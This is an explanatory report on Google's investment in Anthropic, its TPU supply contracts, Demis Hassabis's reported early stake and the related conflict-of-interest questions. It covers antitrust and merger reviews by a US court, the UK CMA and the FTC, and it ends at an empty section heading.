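# Google's investment in Anthropic, its computing contracts with the company, and Demis Hassabis's personal stake

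## Google, DeepMind and Anthropic: who they are and how they are connected

Google and Anthropic both build large artificial intelligence models and sell them to many of the same business customers. Google also owns part of Anthropic and rents it much of the computing capacity its models need. When Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, Google held 13.4% of the company. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes this figure from Anthropic's final prospectus, which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before the share sale. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory until August 2026, reportedly put his own money into Anthropic in its early days. The Financial Times report on this, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor* (May 2026), relies on unnamed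 sources.

### The companies

Alphabet is the listed American company that owns Google, and Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both. Google's businesses include search, YouTube and Google Cloud, which rents data-centre capacity to other companies. Google holds shares in Anthropic and sells it this capacity. Alphabet reports the gains on the shares in its accounts.

Google DeepMind is the laboratory that makes Gemini, Google's family of AI models. It grew out of two research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 for around $650 million, according to Cai's Reuters report, *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*. The Financial Times gives the price as £400 million. Hassabis continued to run DeepMind from London. Google Brain started inside Google in 2011 and did its research separately. OpenAI's ChatGPT caught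 Google off guard in late 2022, and in April 2023 Pichai and Hassabis announced in *Google DeepMind* that the two groups would merge under Hassabis.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was founded in 2021, and its seven co-founders were all still there when it listed. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), Dario Amodei is chief executive and Daniela Amodei is president; Tom Brown leads computing, Jack Clark public benefit, Jared Kaplan science, Sam McCandlish architecture and Chris Olah interpretability research. Revenue rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

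Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that is legally bound to a public purpose. Unlike a charity, it can pay dividends and list its shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, the company has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. That purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The 2021 incorporation document, quoted in Willison (2026), worded it differently, referring to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

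Besides owning shares in Anthropic and renting computers to it, Google lets its cloud customers buy Claude through their Google accounts and keeps a fee on those sales. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Staff also move between Google and Anthropic. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026.

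Much of the capacity that Google supplies runs on its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its output improves, and running the model means using those numbers to produce an answer. Both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which Google designed the TPU to do quickly and cheaply. Many other AI developers rely on graphics processors from Nvidia. Google uses TPUs for Gemini and also rents them to cloud customers, including Anthropic. Google DeepMind can't use a chip while it is assigned to Anthropic, so how Google allocates capacity matters to both laboratories.

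### Hassabis and the August 2026 reshuffle

Outside the industry, Hassabis is best known for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. He and Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Hassabis is also the founder and chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company spun out of DeepMind. From 2023 he also led Google DeepMind, which made him the executive responsible for Gemini, a direct competitor of Claude.

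On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and took the new title of chief scientist of Alphabet, and he kept his job at Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai. An Alphabet spokesperson told Cai that Hassabis would work on the effects of AI on society and would have few direct reports. He would still work closely with Pichai on strategy and advise Kavukcuoglu, according to staff memos excerpted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

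Pichai and Hassabis (2026) gave the official explanation in those memos, which they made public the same day in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as a person) felt close, and that he wanted time to concentrate on the big picture. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role.

Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, that his move away from the chief executive's duties had been at least a year in the making. They said nobody pushed him out and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive and wanted to be a scientist. Axios (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, reported that the change came amid staff protest, senior departures and a months-long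 delay to a flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, spoke to three current employees and one former employee, who described delays, burnout and anger over defence contracts. One engineer said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting from London to California and described Hassabis's new role as an expanded one. Alphabet gave Cai no details about what prompted the changes.

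None of these accounts mentions Hassabis's reported investment in Anthropic. The only link between the investment and the reshuffle is that he stepped down eleven weeks after the Financial Times published its report. If Albergotti's sources are right, the handover was under way by the summer of 2025, well before the newspaper made the stake public, so the publicity is unlikely to have caused it. The reporting on the reshuffle does not cover what Google's management already knew about the investment.

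### How a start-up raises money

A young company with no profits usually cannot borrow much from a bank, so it raises money by selling shares. The earliest buyers are often angel investors, people who invest their own money when the company has little more than a team and a plan. They pay a low price per share and run a high risk of losing their whole investment. A private company in the United States generally does not have to publish a list of its shareholders, so an angel investor's stake can stay out of public view for years.

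Larger sums come later, in funding rounds. In each round, the company and its new investors agree on a price per share, and that price multiplied by the number of shares gives the company's valuation. The company then issues new shares, which dilutes existing shareholders. For example, an investor with one million of a company's 100 million shares owns 1%. If the company issues another 25 million, that stake falls to 0.8%, but if the new investors paid double the old price, it is worth twice as much as before. An early investor in Anthropic could therefore become very rich even as their percentage shrank with every round.

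Investors in these rounds normally receive preferred shares. If the company closes or is sold cheaply, holders of preferred shares get their money back before holders of ordinary shares get anything. This protection matters less when the company is doing well, and preferred shares usually convert into ordinary ones when the company lists on a stock exchange.

A convertible note is a loan that can later turn into shares, on terms set out in the note. Amazon, Anthropic's other big cloud investor, bought notes in 2023 and 2024 that convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At $5.05, each million dollars of notes becomes roughly 198,000 shares, worth about $16.4 million at the $83 a share that the public paid in November 2026.

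Notes also make it harder to say how much of a company an investor owns. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic at the listing, but Lichtenberg reports that it would hold 23.6% if it converted everything. Conversion can also change the published accounts without any new money coming in. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it revalued its holding upward in early 2026 after a new funding round and the conversion of some of its notes into preferred stock.

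Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public when it listed its shares on the stock market, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It also sold $26 billion of shares to a few chosen companies, including Google, in a private placement. The final prospectus lists Google's holding as 13.4%. Reports from the days just before the listing tend to give 13.7%, as does EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), but that was a projection from the preliminary filing.

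### Ownership and votes

A share normally carries two kinds of right. The economic right is a claim on dividends and on the value of the company, so that the holder gains when the company does well. The vote is a say in who sits on the board and in major decisions such as a merger. Most shares bundle the two. Anthropic's structure pulls them apart:

| Share class | Who holds it | Economic rights | Votes |
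|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public and other investors | Full | One per share |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | Full | None, except where the law requires them |
| Class F | A company that the seven co-founders control | None | 50.1% of the total on general stockholder matters |
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake | None | Elects a majority of the board |

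All of Google's shares in Anthropic are Class N. They give Google a claim on more than an eighth of the company's value but ordinarily no vote on who runs it. If Google sells the shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which give the buyer a vote. Google's lack of votes means it has no formal control, but it could still have bargaining power as a computing supplier if Anthropic cannot easily replace it.

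### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when a private interest or a second role could sway a decision that someone owes to another party, even if nobody has done anything wrong. For example, a judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict when that company's case comes before the court, however fairly the judge would rule. The usual remedy is recusal, which means the judge takes no part in the case.

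Codes of conduct commonly distinguish actual, potential and apparent conflicts of interest. Hassabis would have an actual conflict if he owned Anthropic shares while he was chief executive of Google DeepMind and had to advise on how many TPUs Google should rent to Anthropic, because the decision would affect his own wealth. The conflict would be potential if he owned the shares but no such decision had yet reached him. It would be apparent if he had sold them years earlier without anyone outside knowing, because people could still reasonably suspect his motives. Which kind he had depends on when he held the shares and what he decided in that time, so the reported investment alone is not enough to tell.

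Google's own position is different because it doesn't involve a private interest hidden behind an official one. Alphabet's shareholders gain both when Gemini takes a customer from Claude and when Anthropic's shares go up. But Google has several roles with incompatible aims, and Anthropic has to trust a supplier that is also its rival. Anthropic tells investors that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios in the week of the listing that the holdings create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, as Lichtenberg reports.

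### Timeline, 2021 to November 2026

| Date | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Anthropic's founders incorporate the company | Delaware incorporation document, in Willison |
| Date not reported | Hassabis invests in Anthropic | Unnamed people, in the Financial Times |
| By February 2023 | Google becomes an investor in Anthropic | Press reports, later court records |
| April 2023 | Google merges DeepMind and Google Brain under Hassabis | Company announcement by Pichai and Hassabis |
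| January 2024 | The US Federal Trade Commission opens its inquiry into AI partnerships | Regulator's record |
| November 2024 | The UK competition authority ends its review of Google's investment | Regulator's decision |
| March 2025 | The size of Google's holding becomes public | Court documents |
| October 2025 | Google and Anthropic announce a large expansion of Anthropic's TPU use | Company announcements |
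| April 2026 | Google commits more money to Anthropic | Press report, in Fortune |
| 19 May 2026 | The Financial Times reports Hassabis's investment | The newspaper's article |
| 1 June 2026 | Anthropic submits a confidential draft prospectus | Company statement by Anthropic |
| 5 August 2026 | Hassabis moves from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind | Company memos by Pichai and Hassabis |
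| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic files its prospectus publicly | Securities filing by Anthropic |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading on Nasdaq | Final prospectus and market record |

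## What the press has reported about Hassabis's stake

The claim that Hassabis put his own money into Anthropic comes from a Financial Times article of 19 May 2026. Nearly all of its reporting on the investment is in the first two sentences. The newspaper wrote that Hassabis "was an early investor in Anthropic" and that nobody had disclosed the stake before. It cited "people familiar with the matter", who said he had been an angel investor, but did not say how many there were, where they worked or how they knew.

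Most of the article is about companies started by former DeepMind researchers. Using data from PitchBook and Dealroom, two firms that track start-ups, the newspaper counted more than a dozen such companies since 2021, which had raised at least $14 billion in total. It presented the Anthropic stake as a sign of Hassabis's influence across the industry. It did not discuss conflicts of interest, which may be why it left out several facts that matter for judging one.

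The article also reports, citing "people close to the company" (Anthropic), that Dario Amodei considers Hassabis a role model. If the same people told the newspaper about the stake, they may have been well placed to know who Anthropic's early shareholders were. But the article describes the two groups of sources differently, and a reader can't tell whether they overlap.

### Hassabis's other angel investments

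The Financial Times has reported that Hassabis is an angel investor in at least three other businesses. One is Inflection AI, which his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman launched before moving to Microsoft in 2024. Another is Ineffable Intelligence, the company of his longtime collaborator David Silver. The third is Entrepreneurs First, an incubator that helps people start companies.

These investments make the Anthropic report more believable because they show that Hassabis invests his own money in young technology companies, including AI companies. Anthropic is a slightly odd fit, though, because Suleyman and Silver had worked with Hassabis for years, whereas Amodei came from OpenAI, as Semafor pointed out in its summary of the story. The Financial Times did not explain how Hassabis came to invest in Anthropic.

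Matt Clifford, who co-founded Entrepreneurs First, told the newspaper that Hassabis has "a huge amount of soft power at Google and beyond". He said that Hassabis's protégés find it strikingly easy to get money, and that Hassabis's influence grew even though he stayed in London. Clifford knows Hassabis well but is not neutral, since Hassabis is an investor in Clifford's company. None of Clifford's quoted remarks concern the Anthropic stake.

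### What the Financial Times did not report

The article leaves six questions open:

- **The sum.** Without it, nobody outside can tell whether the investment is a large part of Hassabis's wealth or a trivial one.
- **The date or funding round.** Google was an investor in Anthropic by February 2023. Hassabis may have bought his stake before that, or he may have bought into a company that his employer was already backing.
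- **The price.** Anthropic's share price more than quadrupled between its first two big funding rounds, so two people who both count as early investors could have had very different returns.
- **The form of the investment.** Hassabis could have bought shares directly, lent money through a convertible note or gone through a fund.
- **Whether he still owns it.** The newspaper wrote that Hassabis "was" an investor, which fits a stake he has kept as well as one he has sold.
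- **Whether Google knew or approved.** This bears directly on the rules for executives who own part of a rival, which a later section covers.

The missing date matters less because Hassabis was running a Google-owned AI laboratory whenever he invested, although his duties grew with the 2023 merger.

The article includes a company statement, apparently from Google, that praises the "impactful new ventures" of Google DeepMind's former staff but neither confirms nor denies the investment in Anthropic. The article does not mention whether the reporters asked Hassabis, Google or Anthropic about the stake.

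### How other outlets retold the story

Other outlets soon repeated the report, which can make it look better supported than it is. Semafor interpreted the stake as evidence of how concentrated power is at the top of the AI industry, but added no confirmation of its own. Jones's article for Sherwood News, *Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind’s CEO and founder, was also an early Anthropic*, stays close to the original report on the facts but suggests a motive, with a remark about Hassabis making "strategic moves" to profit from AI and the joking subheading "I'm playing all sides, so I always come out on top". The Financial Times had reported nothing about why Hassabis invested.

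Everhem's *Why Demis Hassabis Investing in Anthropic Changes How We View the AI* places Hassabis "among those early believers" in Anthropic's Series A, the May 2021 funding round that raised about $124 million, but cites no source. The Financial Times called him an early investor and an angel investor. Neither term identifies a round, so he could have invested before, during or after the Series A.

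Everhem also claims that Hassabis was "signal-boosting" Anthropic's approach to AI by investing. But his stake was not public until 2026, so it can't have sent a public signal in 2021. At most, Anthropic could have mentioned it privately to help attract other investors, and Everhem offers no evidence that it did.

### Shareholder lists and the prospectus

Published lists of Anthropic's investors do not settle whether Hassabis has a stake. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list from 26 October 2026, names 15 key investors. Only two are individuals: Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led the Series A, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Hassabis is not on the list, but it covers only the most important backers, so a small angel investor would not belong on it. Reuters also calls the Series A Anthropic's first institutional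 financing, so individuals could have invested earlier.

Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, has a longer list in *Anthropic stock*. It names 18 "key investors" for the Series A, including Schmidt and Tallinn but not Hassabis. This isn't a full register of shareholders either, and it seems to count one investor twice, as James McClave and Jim McClave. The absence of Hassabis's name is therefore only weak evidence that he didn't take part.

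A company's prospectus is stronger evidence than a press list because the company is legally responsible for its contents. In its prospectus, Anthropic names the existing stockholders who were selling shares in the offering. American securities rules also require a company to list its directors, top executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. An angel investor with a small stake who sold nothing in the offering would fall into none of these groups. If a prospectus named such a person, that would confirm the investment, but an omission would not disprove it.

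Existing shareholders sold few shares in the offering. Anthropic itself sold roughly 956 million of the 980 million shares on sale, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*. Existing holders sold the other 24 million or so, worth some $2 billion at the offering price. These were little more than 0.1% of all Anthropic's shares, so the great majority of early investors' holdings can't have been part of the sale.

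### How much a report from unnamed people can establish

When a newspaper relies on unnamed sources, its readers have to trust its checks. Editors usually know who the sources are and can ask how they got their information, but readers can't tell whether the sources for the Hassabis story had seen a shareholder register, helped to arrange the investment or only heard about it from a colleague.

There are still good reasons to take the report seriously. The Financial Times cited more than one person and stated the investment as fact in its opening sentence. Documents can show whether someone bought shares, and a newspaper that gets this wrong about a prominent executive risks a public correction or a legal complaint. Hassabis has also made other angel investments, which makes this one more plausible.

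It is therefore reasonable to treat the investment as probable. The newspaper published nothing about its size, date or current value. The report also isn't evidence of misconduct. Hassabis may have told Google about the stake and stayed out of every decision that affected Anthropic, or he may have done neither.

### Eric Schmidt's stake

Bloomberg's reporting on Schmidt also relies on unnamed people but is much more detailed. In its article of 20 October 2026, which The Straits Times ran as *Eric Schmidt’s Anthropic stake set for huge windfall* (2026), these people said that Schmidt invested tens of millions of dollars in the Series A and now owns around 1% of Anthropic. Bloomberg added that it was unclear whether he had sold any shares since. Schmidt and Anthropic declined to comment.

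| | Hassabis | Schmidt |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Unnamed people, in the Financial Times | Unnamed people, in Bloomberg |
| Sum invested | Not reported | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Round | Not reported | Series A, 2021 |
| Present share of Anthropic | Not reported | Around 1% |
| Named in the Reuters and Forge lists | No | Yes |

Schmidt's investment is better established because Reuters and Forge also name him as an investor. His stake in a rival to Google may also raise fewer problems, since someone who has left a company no longer makes decisions for it. Bloomberg describes him as a former chief executive of Google and does not mention any post he held there in 2021, when Hassabis still worked for the company.

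### What an early investment could be worth

Schmidt's stake gives a rough idea of what early investors in Anthropic have made. The illustrative calculations below use invented sums because it is not known how much Hassabis invested or at what price.

*Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reported that Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78. At that price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, and a 1% stake was worth about $15 billion. If Schmidt's "tens of millions" were $30 million and bought what is now 1% of the company, his investment would have grown 500-fold. At the same rate, $100,000 would have become $50 million, and $1 million would have become $500 million.

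Share prices allow a better estimate. Investors in the Series A paid $2.57 a share, according to Forge. Anthropic appears to have split each old share into ten before the listing, so dividing $83 by $2.57 would understate the gain. Forge's records include old share prices of $20.93 and $50.48, and Amazon's notes now convert at almost exactly a tenth of those prices, about $2.09 and $5.05. The total number of shares also suggests a ten-for-one split. In May 2026 a price of $589.01 a share valued the company at $965 billion, which implies about 1.6 billion shares. The listing price implies about 18 billion, including the new ones Anthropic had just sold.

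If the split was ten for one, a Series A investor paid the equivalent of 25.7 cents for each of today's shares, and the investment grew about 323-fold by the listing. At that price, a 1% holding would have cost Schmidt about $46 million, which still fits "tens of millions". The assumed $30 million would have bought only about 0.65%, so the figure of 500 is probably too high.

Investors in the next two rounds, Series B and Series C, paid $11.23 a share, and their money grew about 74-fold:

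| Assumption | Growth by the listing | $100,000 becomes | $1 million becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million bought what is now 1% | 500 times | $50 million | $500 million |
| Series A price, $2.57 | 323 times | $32 million | $323 million |
| Series B or C price, $11.23 | 74 times | $7.4 million | $74 million |

Someone who invested before the Series A may have paid less than $2.57 and done better than any of these. All the figures are before tax and hold only if the investor kept every share.

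Bloomberg's article gives a much larger multiple, noting that a value of $2 trillion would be more than 4,300 times what Anthropic was worth at the Series A. That multiple measures the growth of the whole company, which is more than an early investor's return because later funding rounds diluted the early investors. Allowing for the split, Anthropic had about seven and a half times as many shares at the listing as after the Series A, so an investor who owned 1% in 2021 and bought nothing more would have owned only about 0.13% by November 2026. Bloomberg used PitchBook's valuation of $461 million for the Series A, while Forge gives $623 million. Using Forge's figure would change the company's multiple but not the investor's, which depends only on the share price.

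Forge's records show that Anthropic's share price rose from $56.09 in March 2025 to $589.01 in May 2026. If Hassabis, who was chief executive of Google DeepMind throughout that period, held shares for all of it, their value increased more than tenfold, whatever he paid for them.

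## What courts and competition authorities found about Google's early investment

Google's own stake in Anthropic is much better documented than Hassabis's. Three public bodies examined it between January 2024 and September 2025. A federal court in Washington considered it when deciding how to remedy Google's search monopoly. Britain's merger regulator asked whether Google had gained any control over Anthropic, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the deal alongside two similar ones. All three examined a much smaller relationship than today's. In March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, compared with about $1.5 trillion at the listing.

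### The first $3 billion

*Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the decision that closed the inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives the earliest date. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), an FTC staff report, collects the press figures from late 2023. The later sums come from papers that Anthropic filed in the search case and The New York Times obtained. Data Center Dynamics summarised the papers, and Gruber (2026) quotes the newspaper's article.

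| Date | Event or sum | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Google and Anthropic sign the first version of a side letter | CMA |
| Early 2023 | Google's stake reportedly costs about $300 million | Press reports |
| By October 2023 | Google has invested $550 million since the start of the year | The Wall Street Journal, cited by the FTC |
| 27 October 2023 | Google is reported to have promised up to $2 billion more | The Wall Street Journal, cited by the FTC |
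| 2023 | The companies agree on a convertible note, $750 million of it due in September 2025 | Court filings, quoted by Gruber |
| March 2025 | Google's total investment stands at more than $3 billion | Court filings, in Data Center Dynamics |

It is unclear whether the $550 million includes the earlier $300 million. If it does, and if Google paid its whole pledge, its 2023 investment totals $2.55 billion, and it must have invested at least another $450 million by March 2025.

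A side letter is a contract that gives an investor rights beyond those in the main investment agreement. This one shows Google and Anthropic had a formal relationship months before the press reported the investment. Any stake Hassabis bought after October 2022 would therefore have been in a company already tied to his employer.

### How the search case brought the terms into the open

Anthropic's court filings showed that Google owned 14% of the company and could own no more than 15%. Google had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. If the $750 million note had converted at Anthropic's valuation that month, it would have given Google about another 1.2% of the company, roughly enough to reach the 15% limit.

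These terms became public because of a lawsuit against Google. The Justice Department and 11 states sued the company in October 2020, before Anthropic existed, over contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used such contracts to maintain an illegal monopoly. On 20 November 2024 the plaintiffs proposed a remedy that would have made Google sell its Chrome browser and, as Verdict reported, its stakes in AI companies.

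The plaintiffs were concerned that Google might weaken future competition in search by owning part of the companies that made chatbots. People had started asking chatbots questions that they used to type into a search engine, so chatbots might give Google the competition that other search engines had failed to provide. The Justice Department later warned in its *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Post-Trial Brief* (2025) that Google could get around the other remedies by buying small AI companies or "influencing via investment".

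In February 2025 Anthropic argued against a forced sale, saying that any damage to its business would strengthen its much larger rivals and so create "the very injury to competition" that the government wanted to cure (quoted in Mintz, 2025). It also told the court that Microsoft had invested almost $14 billion in OpenAI (VideoWeek, 2025). Co-founder Tom Brown said the company would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to cut its ties with AI start-ups, according to Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*.

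Anthropic's concern about money was reasonable. Google's 14% stake was worth about $8.6 billion in March 2025, more than twice the $3.5 billion that Anthropic raised in its funding round that month. Anyone who bought the stake would have paid Google, not Anthropic, and might have had less to put into Anthropic's next round. The danger looks smaller now because Anthropic went on to raise money at far higher valuations. But part of its growth depended on Google's money and chips, so its later success doesn't prove that it could have done without Google.

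The government dropped the demand on 7 March 2025 and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments (Justice Department, 2025). Its lawyers said that evidence gathered before the hearing pointed to a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". Google could therefore keep its existing Anthropic shares, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025) reported.

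The New York Times published the 14% figure later that month. Anthropic submitted the filings to the court itself, apparently without being forced to disclose the figure. The commentator Siegler writes that the official versions hid such details, but Anthropic's lawyers sent out an unredacted copy. Anthropic also had a motive to play down Google's power because it wanted the judge to let Google keep its shares.

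Even so, the terms are reliable. A company that misleads a federal judge risks serious penalties, and other evidence supports what Anthropic said. The CMA had already used its legal powers to demand answers from Anthropic and found that Google had no votes and no board seat. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus is also consistent with the finding on votes.

### The judge's ruling on AI investments

The plaintiffs' revised proposal would have required Google to give 30 days' notice before buying any interest in a company with a generative AI product, or before starting or expanding a partnership with one. American law already requires notice of many large deals, with a minimum size of $126.4 million in 2025, but the plaintiffs wanted notice of smaller ones too. Anthropic had concerns about this version too and asked to take part in the remedies proceedings, but the judge refused, according to *Anthropic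 Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix* (Perlman, 2025).

Mehta rejected the notice requirement on 2 September 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). He reasoned that an antitrust remedy has to fit the offence, and that a court can't use one violation to justify policing unrelated future conduct. Google had broken the law through its distribution contracts, and he had not found that it made any illegal acquisition or joint venture. He cited an earlier case in which a judge refused, for much the same reason, to make Microsoft report its investments.

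Mehta did not decide whether Google's AI investments harm competition or whether Google can influence Anthropic, because the case didn't require him to. He named Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity among the chatbots that people now use to find information they once got from search engines. He thought such products were not yet close to replacing search but might prove to be "game changers". Google therefore owns part of a company whose product could one day take business from its search engine.

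Another part of the ruling may help Anthropic. It bars Google from making agreements that stop a phone maker or browser company from offering a competing AI product alongside Google's own, so a phone maker that installs Gemini can also install Claude.

Mehta's final judgment, issued on 5 December 2025, sets rules for six years, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025). Nolan (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* that Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic in April 2026. If Mehta had accepted the notice requirement, Google would have had to tell the plaintiffs about that deal 30 days before completing it, unless merger law already obliged it to report the deal.

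### The British test of "material influence"

The CMA examined whether Google could steer Anthropic, a question Mehta had not addressed. It learned of the side letter on 18 April 2024, while examining Amazon's investment in Anthropic. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) shows that it invited comments from 30 July, opened a formal inquiry on 24 October and announced its decision on 19 November. The American plaintiffs made their demand for a sale the next day.

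British law lets the CMA review a partnership as a merger only if it meets two conditions. First, the two businesses must have "ceased to be distinct", which means one has gained at least some control over the other. The lowest level of control that counts is material influence, the ability to affect how the other company runs its business, including its strategy and commercial aims. An investor can have this influence without a majority of the votes. Second, the company being taken over must have UK turnover of more than £70 million, or the two together must reach a certain share of supply. Silicon Republic puts that share at 25% or more of a UK market.

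The CMA looked first at Google's rights as an investor. Google's shares carried no votes, and its convertible notes could convert only into more non-voting shares. Google had no right to appoint a director. Anthropic confirmed that, as far as it knew, no trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust had ever worked at Google.

The side letter gave Google a right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that this could in principle give Google influence. But other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google when it set its commercial policy.

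They then considered whether Anthropic depended on Google for computing capacity, customers or money. Google's contracts to supply capacity and distribute Claude were not exclusive and did not give Google a veto over Anthropic's decisions. Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider and also sold Claude, and Anthropic kept raising money from a range of investors. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact between them, but most of it was technical and concerned carrying out these contracts.

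The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that it had no power to investigate further because Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's UK turnover was also too low to meet the turnover test. The CMA described Gemini and Claude as two of the leading models, but it did not decide whether the share-of-supply test was met because it had already found no material influence.

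Anthropic welcomed the outcome and called itself "an independent company" in a statement quoted by the East Anglian Daily Times. The decision supports the narrower claim that Google could not steer Anthropic's commercial policy in November 2024. The CMA did not address whether the partnership harmed competition. The published decision omits Google's percentage holding, the sums invested and the share of computing capacity that Google supplied, so outsiders can't fully check the CMA's reasoning about dependence.

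Some of that reasoning still holds. Google ordinarily has no votes, and Anthropic is less likely to depend on Google's money since its record share sale. But Anthropic's UK turnover is unlikely to still be below £70 million. At the exchange rate the CMA used, that was about $88 million, less than 2% of Anthropic's worldwide revenue in 2025.

The bigger change is that Anthropic has since agreed to use far more of Google's chips. The CMA noted that a supplier of computing capacity can gain material influence over an AI developer that becomes dependent on it. Its decision covered the partnership only "in its current form", and a new inquiry would have to reexamine that dependence.

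### Cloud spending, exclusivity and access to information

The FTC's staff focused more on what each side gained from these partnerships than on control. In January 2024 the FTC legally required Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer its questions. Staff published their report a year later. The report is valuable evidence because staff had seen internal documents that no outsider could have obtained.

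The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Two commissioners dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The staff also removed names to protect business secrets, and many findings apply to "at least one" of the three partnerships, so a practice they describe may have involved only Microsoft and OpenAI, for example.

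The report does give figures for each partnership, which its authors took from public sources:

| Partnership | Invested by the cloud company | Cloud spending promised by the AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting commitments made with Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

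On these figures, Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. The staff call this circular spending, because the developer spends much of the cloud company's investment on that company's computing capacity. The cloud company ends up with both the shares and the sales, but it must also pay to provide the capacity.

One cloud company had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate deals, negotiated by different teams. The staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One document listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among the reasons for the partnership. Another noted that the risk was limited, because the cloud company could resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner couldn't pay.

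The partnerships differed in how exclusive they were. OpenAI had publicly agreed to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. At least one partnership required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as current as those it sold directly, and barred it from launching a new model on its own service first. Because the staff's account is anonymised, it is unclear whether Google had such a right, but the CMA found that Google's contracts with Anthropic were not exclusive. Even without an exclusive contract, a developer can find it hard to leave a supplier, since it may have promised to spend a fixed sum there and built its software around that supplier's chips.

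The staff were also concerned that a cloud company that owns part of one AI developer might have a reason to limit the capacity it offers to that developer's competitors. Google DeepMind's own need for chips complicates that incentive for Google.

The findings about what cloud companies learn from their AI partners matter most for Google's conflict of interest. At least one cloud company received its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and one of the companies described an AI developer's financial information as "very sensitive". Some partnerships gave the cloud company access to details of the developer's models and training methods. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another expected to learn years in advance what kind of data centres AI developers would need.

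None of these examples can be attributed to Google. The CMA's finding that most contact between Google and Anthropic was technical is only partly reassuring, because technical discussions can reveal commercially useful facts. To supply chips, Google has to know roughly how much capacity Anthropic wants and when. That information could help Google, as a competitor, estimate the scale of Anthropic's next models, even if it had no say in how Anthropic was run.

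## The investment contracts: what Google paid, what it promised and what it owns

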